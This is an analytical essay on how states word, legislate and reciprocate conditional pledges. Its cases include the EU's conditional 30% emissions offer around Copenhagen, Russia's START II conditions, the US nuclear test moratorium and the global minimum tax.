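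Results from climate policy probably understate the value of making an offer conditional in an arms race. Cutting emissions alone costs a country money but seldom makes it less secure, while a country that stops building weapons alone may be in danger. Voters who support unconditional climate action might reasonably want a condition on a pledge to stop building weapons.

A conditional offer is most likely to help when rivals would exploit a firm one and the offering state is important enough for its restraint to matter to them. It also gives cautious states a way to learn about each other. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, found that a simplified version of pledge-and-review bargaining made groups more efficient in every setting they tried. They think it let conditional cooperators (people who cooperate only when others do) test their partners without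 risk.

A condition is least useful to a state that would act anyway. If rivals can tell, they have no reason to offer anything in return for its restraint, and by waiting for them the state gives up the chance to lead by example.

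## Writing a condition that can be judged met

A state that makes a conditional offer has to say what would satisfy the condition and who decides. Around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, several rich countries promised deeper cuts in greenhouse gases if others did enough, but they did not define "enough" in terms that anyone could check or say who would decide.

The most prominent offer came from the European Union, which had already passed laws to cut its emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020. Its environment ministers promised in *EU position for the Copenhagen Climate Conference* (Council of the European Union, 2009) to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries contributed "adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities".

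The conference produced no binding treaty. Leaders of 29 governments agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, which asked developed countries to submit their 2020 targets by the end of January 2010. That month, Harrison (2010) reported on a draft EU letter that kept the firm 20% target and repeated the offer of 30% (*European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer*).

### The other offers

The talks took place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose secretariat collected the targets. The UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets* (2011) includes these four, all for 2020:

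| Country | Firm cut | Conditional cut | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | Up to 15% | A weaker global deal in which major developing economies "commit to substantially restraining their emissions" and advanced economies make commitments "comparable to Australia's" |
| Australia | (as above) | 25% | "An ambitious global deal capable of stabilizing" greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower |
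| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | "A fair and effective international framework in which all major economies participate", and their agreement on "ambitious targets" |
| New Zealand | None | 10–20% below 1990 | A global agreement that limits warming to 2°C, with "comparable efforts" by developed countries, action by major developing emitters "fully commensurate with their respective capabilities", effective forestry rules and a broad carbon market |
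| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts "in line with the objective of a maximum 2 °C global temperature rise" |

Australia, New Zealand and the EU each set conditions that compared other countries' efforts with their own. Canada promised to match whatever target the US Congress enacted, while the US target assumed a climate bill that Congress never passed. Heitzig and colleagues' method of finding the largest set of cuts that satisfies everyone's conditions would not have helped, because it needs numbers and these conditions had almost none.

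The same document called for developed countries together to cut emissions to about 30% below 1990 levels, and for developing countries to keep theirs 15–30% below what was expected. The EU ministers could have used these figures in the condition, but they left them out and treated them as goals for the talks. The condition was especially vague about developing countries. That part mattered a great deal in Washington, where the Senate had set its own condition in the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, which the next section covers.

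### Why nobody could settle what "comparable" meant

The ministers listed four criteria for judging other developed countries: their ability to pay, their potential to cut emissions, what they had already done, and their population trends and total emissions. They promised a "balanced combination" of these but gave no weights, and the EU itself was to do the judging.

The criteria can lead to different conclusions. Russia's emissions collapsed along with its economy in the 1990s, so Russia scored well on early cuts and had less money to spend. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) accepted that Russia could do less than others, but not that it could do nothing, which its offer appeared to allow.

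Negotiators under the Convention were no closer to an answer. The heading of their agenda item, which appears in the UNFCCC's *Additional information relating to the quantified economy-wide emission reduction targets* (2012), called for "comparability of efforts" while taking account of differences in national circumstances. Almost any country could use its circumstances to explain why its effort looked smaller. The UNFCCC secretariat's technical paper, *Quantified economy-wide emission reduction targets by developed country Parties to the Convention* (2012), notes that governments had agreed on no approach, method or metric, and labels its comparisons illustrative only.

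Accounting was another problem. The Commission calculated that the developed countries' offers added up to a cut of 12–18% from 1990 levels. But some countries had large stocks of unused emission permits from the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty, and others wanted credit for forests that were already absorbing carbon. If the rules let countries count both the permits and the forests, the same offers could amount to anything from a 2% cut to a 3% increase.

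### One American offer on several scales

The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels. By the Commission's figures, US emissions were 7,082 million tonnes in 2005 and 6,084 million in 1990. A 17% cut would leave 5,878 million tonnes, only 3.4% below the 1990 level.

The EU's emissions, by contrast, had fallen from 5,573 million tonnes in 1990 to 5,119 million in 2005. A 20% cut from the 1990 level leaves 4,458 million tonnes, which is 12.9% below the 2005 level. The EU's firm offer was therefore nearly six times as large as the American one when measured from 1990, but smaller when measured from 2005.

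Other measures give other answers. In this table the last row comes from the European Commission and the rest from the UNFCCC's technical paper.

| Measure | EU, firm 20% | EU, conditional 30% | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from 1990 | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| Cut from 2005 | 13% | 24% | 17% |
| Cut from 2009 | 3% | 15% | 10% |
| Cut in emissions per head, 1990–2020 | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Emissions per head in 2020 | 8.8 tonnes | 7.7 tonnes | 17.0 tonnes |
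| Cut in emissions per unit of output, 1990–2020 | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| Carbon price needed in 2020, without trading | €34 | €69 | €32–33 |

An early base year gives countries credit for early action, but also for economic collapse. Ukraine offered 20% below 1990, which would have let its emissions rise to 77% above their 2005 level. A late base year rewards countries that let their emissions grow first. In 2009, a recession year, the EU's emissions were already 17% below 1990, so its firm offer required a further cut of only 3 percentage points over the next eleven years.

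Measuring emissions per head allows for population growth, which the UNFCCC expected to be 36% in the US and about 7% in the EU between 1990 and 2020. On this measure, the American offer was a larger cut than the EU's firm one. But the average American would still have emitted almost twice as much as the average European. Data cannot settle whether the size of the cut or the remaining level matters more, because that is a question of fairness.

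Emissions per unit of output show how cleanly an economy produces things. On this measure, the American offer and the EU's firm offer were almost identical. But the figure can improve while emissions grow. China offered to cut its carbon emissions per unit of output by 40–45% from 2005 to 2020. The Commission calculated that if China's economy grew by 8–9% a year, its emissions could still rise by 72–118%.

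Marginal cost is the cost of the last tonne a country has to cut, and economists usually estimate it as the carbon price that would achieve the target. In the Commission's model, the American offer was about level with the EU's firm 20% and far below its 30%. Japan's offer would have needed a price of about €136, so Japan had the strongest claim to be doing more than its share. But modelled prices depend on the cost estimates used. *Greenhouse gas emission reduction targets for 2030* (Hof, Brink and colleagues, 2012) tested two sets of estimates for a 40% EU cut by 2030, and the carbon tax needed was $80 a tonne with one and $150 with the other. The UNFCCC left costs out of its comparison partly because published estimates vary so much.

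Countries can also compare the total cost of their cuts as a share of national income. These shares differ even under an equal carbon price. In Hof and colleagues' results, a common carbon tax would cost the EU 0.24% of its income and China 0.74%, because China's economy used more carbon for each unit of output.

Hof and colleagues did this work because the Dutch government wanted to make a later conditional offer more concrete. They asked what other countries would have to do by 2030 to match an EU cut of 40%, using three definitions of a fair share. All figures are cuts from 1990:

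| Country | Emissions per head converge by 2050 | Equal carbon tax | Equal cost as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 31% | 25% |
| Canada | 30% | 17% | 12% |
| Japan | 45% | 36% | 34% |

The American figure barely depends on the definition, while Canada's more than doubles. The definition therefore matters much more for some pairs of countries than for others, and negotiators could find out which pairs before they start arguing. Comparable cuts may still be too small for the overall goal. With equal costs as a share of income, a 40% EU cut would leave global emissions too high to limit warming to 2°C, and the EU would have to cut 45–47%.

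### The EU's trigger in law

In April 2009, eight months before Copenhagen, the EU wrote its 30% offer into law by amending its emissions trading directive. The directive caps emissions from power plants and factories and lets companies trade permits. Article 28 of the amended directive described how the EU would move to 30%. Once the EU signed an international agreement leading to mandatory cuts of more than 20%, the Commission had three months to report on several subjects, including whether other developed countries had promised comparable cuts and how the change would affect European industry. The Commission would then, "as appropriate", propose a new law, which the European Parliament and the Council would have to pass.

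So even a perfect result at Copenhagen would not have triggered a 30% cut automatically. The article also seems close to circular, since it applied only after the EU had signed an agreement that already required a cut of more than 20%. It set out how the EU would carry out a deeper commitment once it had made one. The Copenhagen Accord was not binding, so the procedure never started.

The Commission assessed the offers anyway in May 2010. It found the American offer too weak by the ministers' criteria, because the United States was richer than the EU, had done less so far and emitted more per unit of output. Japan's 25% offer met the criteria, but it depended entirely on an agreement that did not exist. Together, the developed countries' offers came to 12–18% below 1990 levels, against the 25–40% that scientists considered necessary.

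The EU's offer does not appear to have drawn much from other countries. In September 2009, the European Commission's *Stepping up international climate finance* put the total at 9–16.5%, which included guesses for countries without formal offers. The estimate for the United States was up to 7% below 1990 levels, based on a bill that the House of Representatives had passed. The United States eventually offered half that.

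The EU never moved to 30%. The UNFCCC's *Compilation* (2014), updated from 2011, still lists the EU's firm 20% and conditional 30%. By then Japan had replaced its 25% with a cut of 3.8% from 2005, or about 3% above 1990. New Zealand had adopted a firm 5% and kept its old offer open. Article 28, on the adjustments that would apply once the EU approved an international climate agreement, was still in the directive in April 2018, less than three years before the 2020 deadline.

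EU emissions without the United Kingdom were about a quarter below 1990 in 2019 and around 30% below in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic shut down much of the economy. The EU came close to the higher figure even though nobody had met its condition. This suggests that part of the extra cut it was withholding would have happened anyway. Other governments could have suspected as much from the 2009 figures, so they had little reason to offer anything in return.

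The condition may still have made a difference. A binding 30% target in 2010 would have limited emissions throughout the decade, not only in one abnormal year. It would also have tightened the permit market, where the recession had left companies with so many spare permits that the Commission expected little pressure for new cuts in the following years.

### Conditions that depend on money

Many developing countries have set two targets under the Paris Agreement, one that they will meet alone and a higher one that depends on outside help. Most of the conditional pledges that Aklin and colleagues counted depend on finance. Donors can meet this condition, unlike the EU's, without changing their own emissions. Money is also much easier to count than effort, so a finance condition should be easy to judge as long as the pledge gives an amount.

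Conditional pledges from the Copenhagen period generally did not state their conditions clearly enough for anyone to judge whether they had been met. South Africa offered to cut its emissions 34% below their expected level by 2020 if it received finance, technology and training, but the Commission noted that it did not specify how much support it needed or for which measures. Mexico offered a 30% cut if it received "adequate" support. China, India and Brazil cited the climate convention's provisions on funding for developing countries, and the Commission could not tell whether they meant this as a condition.

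The size of the promised cut can be as hard to determine as the price. South Africa's expected emissions level apparently came from a national study that projected about 800 million tonnes for 2020. A 34% cut from that level leaves about 528 million tonnes. Another model that the Commission consulted projected only about 600 million tonnes, which would make the same target a 12% cut. A donor would want to know which projection applied before paying.

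A finance condition also doesn't specify who must pay. If any of twenty rich countries could satisfy it, each can wait for the others. A pledge that names an amount, a fund and a payment date at least lets everyone check whether the money has arrived.

### A number, a date, a judge, a default and steps

Article 27 of the same EU directive, just before the article with the 30% trigger, contains a much better condition. It lets a member state exempt a small plant from emissions trading if it emitted less than 25,000 tonnes in each of the previous three years and other policies cut its emissions as much as trading would. The government notifies the Commission and publishes the details for comment. The Commission can object during a six-month period that begins three months later, and if it doesn't, the exemption counts as approved. If the plant ever emits 25,000 tonnes or more in a year, it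 returns to the scheme for the rest of the trading period.

Exempting a boiler house is much less contentious than reaching a climate deal, but most of these features carry over.

The condition should use a number that people can read from a public record. No one can read Australia's 450 parts per million from an agreement about 2020, because it also depends on what countries do afterwards. The Commission cited studies in which the 2020 emissions compatible with a 2°C limit ranged from 40 to 48.3 billion tonnes. The most ambitious offers would have left emissions at about 48.7 billion tonnes, so Australia could have argued at length about whether its condition had been met. An emissions total from a national inventory is a safer choice, as long as the condition also fixes the base year and how to count forests and traded permits.

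A condition needs a date by which others must act and a date on which the offer expires. The EU's offer to cut emissions 30% by 2020 had neither. Such an offer means less each year it stays open, because less time remains to make the cut.

Choosing who judges the condition is harder. Few governments will let an outsider commit them to something expensive, and a government that judges its own condition can always find that others fell short. One compromise is to have an outside body publish the figure and give the government a fixed period to object, with reasons. The UNFCCC secretariat could have calculated the figure for the EU, since it was already producing such figures.

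The default determines what happens if the judge stays silent, and it should depend on which mistake is worse. If a state wrongly concludes that others have met a climate condition, it spends some money on cuts that are useful anyway, so silence can reasonably count as a finding that the condition is met. If a state wrongly concludes that a rival has stopped building missiles, it may be in danger, so silence should leave it free to act.

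Finally, a condition can have steps or a sliding scale, so that partly meeting it triggers part of the pledge. Australia's three levels went some way toward this. Suppose the EU had promised to exceed 20% once the other developed countries' combined offers passed 10% below 1990, adding half a point for each further point, so that it reached 30% when they did. According to the UNFCCC's 2012 figures, their most ambitious offers came to about 12.6%. The EU would then have had to cut 21.3%, or roughly 73 million tonnes a year more than with a 20% cut. That is a small increase, but every other government would have known how much more the EU would cut if they raised their offers further.

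Even this version is flawed, because about 60% of the 12.6% came from Russia and Ukraine, whose emissions had already fallen below their targets in the 1990s. Measured from 2005, the same offers come to about 9% and would have triggered nothing. A formula moves the argument about comparability to the drafting stage, which is a better time for it because nobody yet knows exactly who will benefit.

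### Spotting a condition meant to fail

A condition that a state hopes nobody will meet can look the same as a careless one, so the outcome is weak evidence of the state's motives. The wording gives some clues. Japan required the participation of "all major economies", which gave each of them a veto. New Zealand listed five requirements. If each had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of all five being met was only about 17%. A condition is also suspicious if it demands something the other side has already refused or has no power to deliver.

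A government's later conduct is better evidence of its intent. If it expects to carry out the larger promise, it should be working out how. The EU had a procedure in law for this, and the Commission studied the costs and named the countries that fell short. The EU's vague wording seems to come more from 27 governments having to agree on one sentence than from a plan to avoid the larger promise, though these documents aren't enough to be sure. Such a plan would seem much more likely if the EU had made its condition stricter as other countries came closer to meeting it.

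Another government can also test an offer by suggesting a number. If Washington had asked whether 25% below 2005 levels would be enough, the EU would have had a good reason to answer, since it said it wanted the deal. An evasive reply might only mean that the EU was holding out for better terms, as Fearon thinks Dulles was. If the government that made the offer still won't name any figure that would satisfy it after several rounds, other governments should plan as if the larger promise did not exist.

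## Binding a government through its own legislature

A government that names a clear condition can still change its mind, or lose an election to someone who disagrees. Writing the pledge into domestic law makes it harder to abandon. A later government then has to find the votes for repeal and argue for it in public, which takes time and gives other states some warning.

Legislation may bind a government only weakly. The EU's law on a conditional 30% emissions cut still left the decision to a further vote, and Canada repealed its Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in 2012. Legislatures have set conditions on joining an agreement, imposed restraint that ends if a rival moves, withdrawn a commitment to match a rival's position, and penalized those who stay out. These laws differ in who can trigger them, how hard they are to repeal, and whether other states believed them.

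### Conditions on joining

On July 25, 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the Senate opposed signing any climate agreement that set new emission limits for developed countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The Senate also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

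Anyone could check the first condition against a draft treaty. But in the 1995 Berlin Mandate, governments had agreed to exempt developing countries from new commitments in that round of talks, and the senators objected to this in their preamble. They were demanding something the negotiators had already ruled out, which is one sign of a condition meant to fail. Still, the 95–0 vote must have included senators who wanted a treaty.

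The resolution expressed only "the sense of the Senate", so nobody ever had to repeal it. An article that a senator placed in the Congressional Record (1997) called it "non-binding". It carried weight because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 vote, any 34 can block one.

The White House took the Senate's warning seriously. In October 1997, according to a later Wisconsin Legislature resolution, President Clinton pledged that the United States would accept no binding obligations in Kyoto unless key developing nations "meaningfully participate". Senators immediately disagreed about whether this softer wording met their condition. One insisted in the Congressional Record that it did not, but noted that some colleagues thought it did.

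Other governments concluded the Kyoto Protocol without meeting either version of the U.S. condition. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, would not submit it to the Senate until developing countries made commitments. They didn't, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. It entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

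The resolution remained part of the climate debate for years. Before the Copenhagen conference, the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any new agreement that violated the resolution should fail too. In 2016 President Obama bypassed the Senate by joining the Paris Agreement without asking for a vote.

Russia's parliament put its conditions for START II in a binding law. The treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have cut each side's deployed strategic nuclear weapons to 3,000–3,500. The US Senate approved it in 1996. Russia's lower house, the Duma, approved it only in April 2000, by 288 votes to 131 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II*.

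Russia's law ratifying START II tied it to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, in two main ways. According to the translation in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, Article 9 barred Russia from bringing START II into force until the United States had ratified a 1997 protocol to it and several 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty. Article 2 gave Russia the right to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

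Article 9 was well drafted in most respects, since it named the documents and anyone could see whether Washington had ratified them. But only the US Senate could satisfy it. Two days before the Duma voted, Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000) predicted conditions like these and were pessimistic about the Senate. The Senate never approved the ABM agreements, so START II never took effect.

Article 2 left more to judgment because it also listed any state's military decisions that threatened Russia's security, and the president had to consult parliament before acting. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia then abandoned START II. Bellona (2002) reported that Russia's defense minister denied this was retaliation, while some Foreign Ministry officials blamed Washington.

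American leaders had good reason to believe the threat, since it was in a published law, but they apparently wanted missile defenses more than START II. The threat was also weaker than it looked because the same law called for a further treaty at the "lowest possible levels" and referred to Russia's economic situation, so Washington could expect the Russian arsenal to shrink anyway. The two presidents had already signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty, the month before.

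### Restraint that lapses if a rival moves

In 1992 Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which barred the United States from conducting underground nuclear tests after September 30, 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". If one did, the ban would lift. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the wording and the later history.

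Congress's ban on nuclear testing would end if any other state tested, whether or not that state was a rival and whatever the size of the explosion. Congress named nobody to decide whether a test had occurred and provided no way to restore the ban afterwards.

India tested on May 11, 1998, less than twenty months after the ban began. Pakistan followed on May 28, as the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) recounts, and North Korea began testing in 2006. On a plain reading, India's test lifted the ban in 1998, but the sentence containing the ban is still in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*. Congress rewrote the section in 2013 and kept the 1996 date.

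The amendment probably mattered most while it was still intact and governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. When Senators Kyl and Reid proposed loosening the amendment's ban in 1996, the administration warned in a letter printed in the Congressional Record that this could derail the talks. The energy secretary also said the American moratorium had contributed significantly to nonproliferation.

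Those were the administration's own claims, and American restraint did not stop other states from testing in the short run. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that China and France both announced during the negotiations that they needed more tests. Both stopped in 1996, but the treaty they were about to sign explains this at least as well as American law does.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only after all 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. American presidents kept up the moratorium on nuclear testing anyway, so for about 28 years the restraint has rested on policy.

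The American pledge not to test nuclear weapons may not have needed a law to be credible. The United States conducted 1,054 tests, more than half of the world's total, and has better computer simulations than its rivals. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that renewed testing would help Russia and China catch up. If Hecker is right, the United States does better when no one tests than when everyone does, and it would gain little by testing first.

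### Nuclear testing in late 2026

President Trump put the moratorium in doubt in October 2025 by announcing that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a UN conference in Geneva that Trump was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated those countries' own moratoria. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the statement. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny the accusation.

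The accusation against China concerns a possible very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who opposes renewed testing, calls the available seismic data inconclusive. Inspectors could visit such a site at short notice only if the CTBT were in force.

India's test has already lifted the 1992 ban, so the president needs no finding about China to resume testing. If the ban were still in force, the dispute over China would matter a great deal, because lawyers would have to decide whether a tiny explosion counts as "a nuclear test" and whose evidence settles the question. Environmental and safety laws still apply, but the president can waive them by declaring a national emergency. The main delay would be preparing a test, which would take 24 to 36 months.

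Officials have sent mixed signals about nuclear testing. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that the country did not need explosive tests, but acknowledged that the president could choose them (Salem 2026, *Wright*). In August, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said suspected Chinese testing justified preparing to resume tests (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). In October, Kimball said that no state was openly violating the treaty.

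At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Some members of Congress want to restore a working ban on nuclear tests. Bills from late 2025, listed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, would prohibit tests, require congressional approval for them, or withhold funding for a year. The most interesting proposal for the design of triggers is *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Horsford, 2026). Steven Horsford, a representative from Nevada, where the United States held most of its tests, drafted it for a House bill in June 2026.

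Horsford's text counts only foreign tests conducted after it becomes law, so India's would no longer matter. It defines a test as any release of fission energy from an explosively formed critical mass, which settles the argument over whether very small tests count. A foreign test would not lift the ban by itself, but it would allow the president to ask Congress for permission to test, with at least 180 days' notice. Approval would need two-thirds of the Senate.

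### Mirrored reversals

Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000. In October 2023 President Putin suggested that Russia could mirror the American position by withdrawing its ratification. Parliament unanimously passed the necessary law within weeks, and the withdrawal took effect in November.

The United States had done nothing new to provoke this. It had signed the treaty in 1996 and never ratified it. The trigger was in effect Putin's decision to stop tolerating a difference that had existed for 23 years. Ratification had looked like a lasting commitment, but undoing it took about a month, which shows how little a legislature adds to a promise when the president can count on its support.

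The withdrawal had little immediate legal effect. The treaty was not in force, so Russia had only a signatory's limited duties both before and after. The withdrawal did make it harder for the treaty to enter into force, because the number of required states that had ratified fell from 36 to 35.

Russia's decision to revoke its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty probably did little to reduce American trust. The State Department had accused Russia since 2019 of nuclear experiments above zero yield, so the ratification had not reassured the Americans even when it was in force. Russia says it will not test first. Putin promised in 2025 to "respond in kind" if others tested, and in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, again promised a response, according to RT's *Ульянов* (2026).

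The two governments are now making nearly the same pledge. According to Energy Daily, Yeaw has explained that an "equal basis" presumes a response to a standard that Russia or China has already set. These pledges would support each other if both sides could see every test and agreed on what counts as a test.

Governments don't agree on what counts as a nuclear test. The Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies study that found Russia and China may regard some very small nuclear experiments as allowed. Washington could therefore resume testing in response to a Russian experiment that Moscow doesn't consider a test. Moscow would then believe that Washington had tested first and would respond with its own test, and each government would think it had kept its word.

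### Laws that penalize staying out

A legislature can also make it expensive for other states not to participate, as with the global minimum tax. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate.

Suppose a company based in country A earns €100 million in country B, which taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, the company's tax is €10 million short of the 15% global minimum. B can collect the difference with a domestic top-up tax. If B doesn't, A can collect it from the parent company. If A hasn't adopted the minimum tax rules either, the undertaxed profits rule lets other participating countries where the company operates collect the money, in proportion to its staff and physical assets there.

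The company pays the €10 million in every case, so B can no longer attract it with a low rate, and B loses revenue if it lets others collect the tax. Tax authorities apply the tax based on a calculation, without needing a diplomatic finding that B has misbehaved.

Repeal is very hard in the EU because the rules are in a tax directive, which can be changed only if all 27 governments agree. Low-tax countries took the threat seriously. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both introduced domestic top-up taxes from 2025.

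The United States also believed the threat and opposed it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries that used the undertaxed profits rule. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt US-based groups from the rule, and Congress dropped the proposed tax increase.

The wider group of participating countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. For financial years starting in 2026, US-based groups no longer face the parent-company charge or the undertaxed profits rule, though they still owe domestic top-up taxes. In the example, if A is the United States, B can still collect the €10 million, but no other country can.

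The EU didn't have to amend its directive to grant an exemption, because the text already allowed exemptions under international agreements that all member states had accepted. Such a provision can make a law easy to suspend for one powerful country, even if the law is almost impossible to repeal.

Penalties that apply automatically don't always deter, either. A 1977 American law, the Glenn Amendment, cut off aid to any state that set off a nuclear device, except the recognized nuclear powers. Clinton imposed its sanctions two days after India's first test of 1998. Pakistan had just seen them applied, but it tested anyway because India was its more immediate worry.

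### Stronger negotiators and minority vetoes

The economist Thomas Schelling popularized the idea that a negotiator can gain from having tied hands. A diplomat who can truthfully say "my legislature will never accept that" may get better terms. But the legislature may reject every deal the other side would accept.

Suppose two states are dividing gains worth 10. Without a deal, the first would get 3, and the second would get 3 if it is flexible or 5 if it is firm. The first state's legislature refuses any share below 6. Whenever a deal is possible, the states settle halfway between the lowest and highest shares that both sides would accept.

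| First state's result | Flexible rival | Firm rival |
|---|---|---|
| No legislative condition | 5 | 4 |
| Legislature insists on 6 | 6.5 | 3 (no deal) |

In this invented example, the condition gains 1.5 against a flexible rival and loses 1 against a firm one, so it is worth imposing only if the rival is more than 40% likely to be flexible. Before imposing a condition, a legislature should therefore ask how well the other side could do without an agreement.

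Developing countries could do quite well without meeting the Senate's terms in 1997, and so could the United States without START II in 2001. Both conditions were believable, but neither moved the other side. The minimum tax worked on countries that stood to lose revenue but was relaxed for one that could retaliate. These are only a few cases, and each outcome had other causes, but together they give little support to the idea that a government usually wins concessions by tying its own hands.

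START II is a clear example of a minority veto in the US Senate. The Duma made its own ratification depend on further Senate approval, which let any 34 senators who wanted missile defenses block a treaty that the Senate had already approved. The Senate votes on Byrd-Hagel and the CTBT are not examples, because no senator voted against Byrd-Hagel and a majority voted against the CTBT.

A supermajority rule favors whatever happens if nobody acts. When a treaty has not taken effect, inaction usually means no restraint. Under Horsford's proposal, inaction would mean continued restraint, because 34 senators could block a test. An American promise not to test first would then be much more believable, since a president could not abandon it alone.

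The promise to respond would be less believable, however, because the same 34 senators could refuse permission even after an unmistakable Russian or Chinese test, and a rival might count on that. Congress could preserve more of the credibility of both promises by requiring two-thirds of the Senate for a first test but only a simple majority once a foreign state had openly tested.

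## Writing reciprocity into the agreement

A domestic law binds only the government that passes it, but governments can also agree in advance on what each may do if another breaks the rules or never joins. A reciprocity clause does this by making one party's duty depend on another's performance. Without one, as in the earlier ten-state example, seven states can remain bound to show restraint after three have left. The drafter's main choice is how many states to release when one breaks the rules.

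### One outsider releases everyone

The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on land war, which covered the treatment of prisoners, both contained an "all participate" clause. The 1899 rules applied only to wars between parties and would "cease to be binding" once a non-party joined either side (Legal Tools). The 1907 rules applied "only if all the belligerents are parties" (HaMoked).

A government that expects to fight a coalition might well want such a clause, to avoid following rules that some of its enemies can ignore. But the clause makes everyone's protection depend on the least committed state. Suppose a treaty lapses unless all 40 of its members comply, and each has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 comply is 0.95^40, or about 13%. For a 50% chance, each state would have to be about 98.3% likely to comply.

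The Hague clause depended only on whether every belligerent had joined the convention, so a violation by one party did not release the others. Serbia fought in the First World War from the start without having ratified the 1907 convention, so on a strict reading the convention never applied to that war. A belligerent could also escape the rules by recruiting an ally that had not joined. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war dropped this condition and bound the belligerents that had joined, even if others had not. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal got around the Hague clause by holding that the rules had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

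### Restraint only towards those who reciprocate

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Its text, reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, binds each state only towards others that have ratified it. Many governments narrowed this obligation further with reservations. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) gives the usual wording, under which the reserving state "shall cease to be bound" towards any state whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, break the ban. France made such a reservation in 1926, and the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad (1955), prints a Romanian one.

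The reservations weakened the ban much less than a Hague-style clause would have. Forty parties form 780 pairs of states. If one party uses gas, the other 39 may use it against that party, but the ban still holds for the remaining 741 pairs. The reservations also cover the violator's allies. If it has four, the other 35 states may use gas against all five, which removes the ban from 175 pairs. This gives states a reason to restrain their allies, but it also exposes them to retaliation for an ally's use of gas that they may have opposed.

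NTI describes the result as a no-first-use agreement. It had no verification mechanism, so each government decided for itself whether its enemy had used gas. A false or mistaken accusation could start the gas warfare that the Protocol was meant to prevent. A government that wanted to be able to retaliate in kind also had to keep gas weapons.

Later bans bind each party whatever the others do. The 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons forbid possession as well as use, and parties promise "never under any circumstances" to break them. Most states have also withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol, as Ireland did in February 1972 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Withdrawal of reservations made upon accession by Ireland*, 1972). States could probably accept unconditional bans because they had other ways to answer a gas attack. A state whose only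 good answer is the forbidden weapon would find an unconditional promise much harder to make.

### Loosening the limits by degrees

A treaty can also let its parties relax a limit without abandoning it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, but not those of France or Italy. Article 21, the treaty's "escalator", let a party notify the others and increase its own tonnage if it believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The others could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same kind of ship.

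The destroyer limits were 150,000 tons each for the United States and the Commonwealth, and 105,500 for Japan. Suppose Britain had answered French building by adding 10%, or 15,000 tons. The United States could then have added 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550, a total of 25,550 tons in navies that had no dispute with France. The rule preserved the balance among the three parties, but it meant that Britain could not respond to a rival without allowing the other two parties to build more.

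The next naval treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, limited the size of ships and guns instead of total tonnage. Article 25, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, allowed a party to exceed the limits if a non-party authorized, built or acquired an oversized ship, but only as far as the party thought its security required. That party had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and they all had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, the parties could go ahead, subject to anything they had agreed. A separate article covered other changes of circumstances, but a party could not invoke it because another party was building within the limits.

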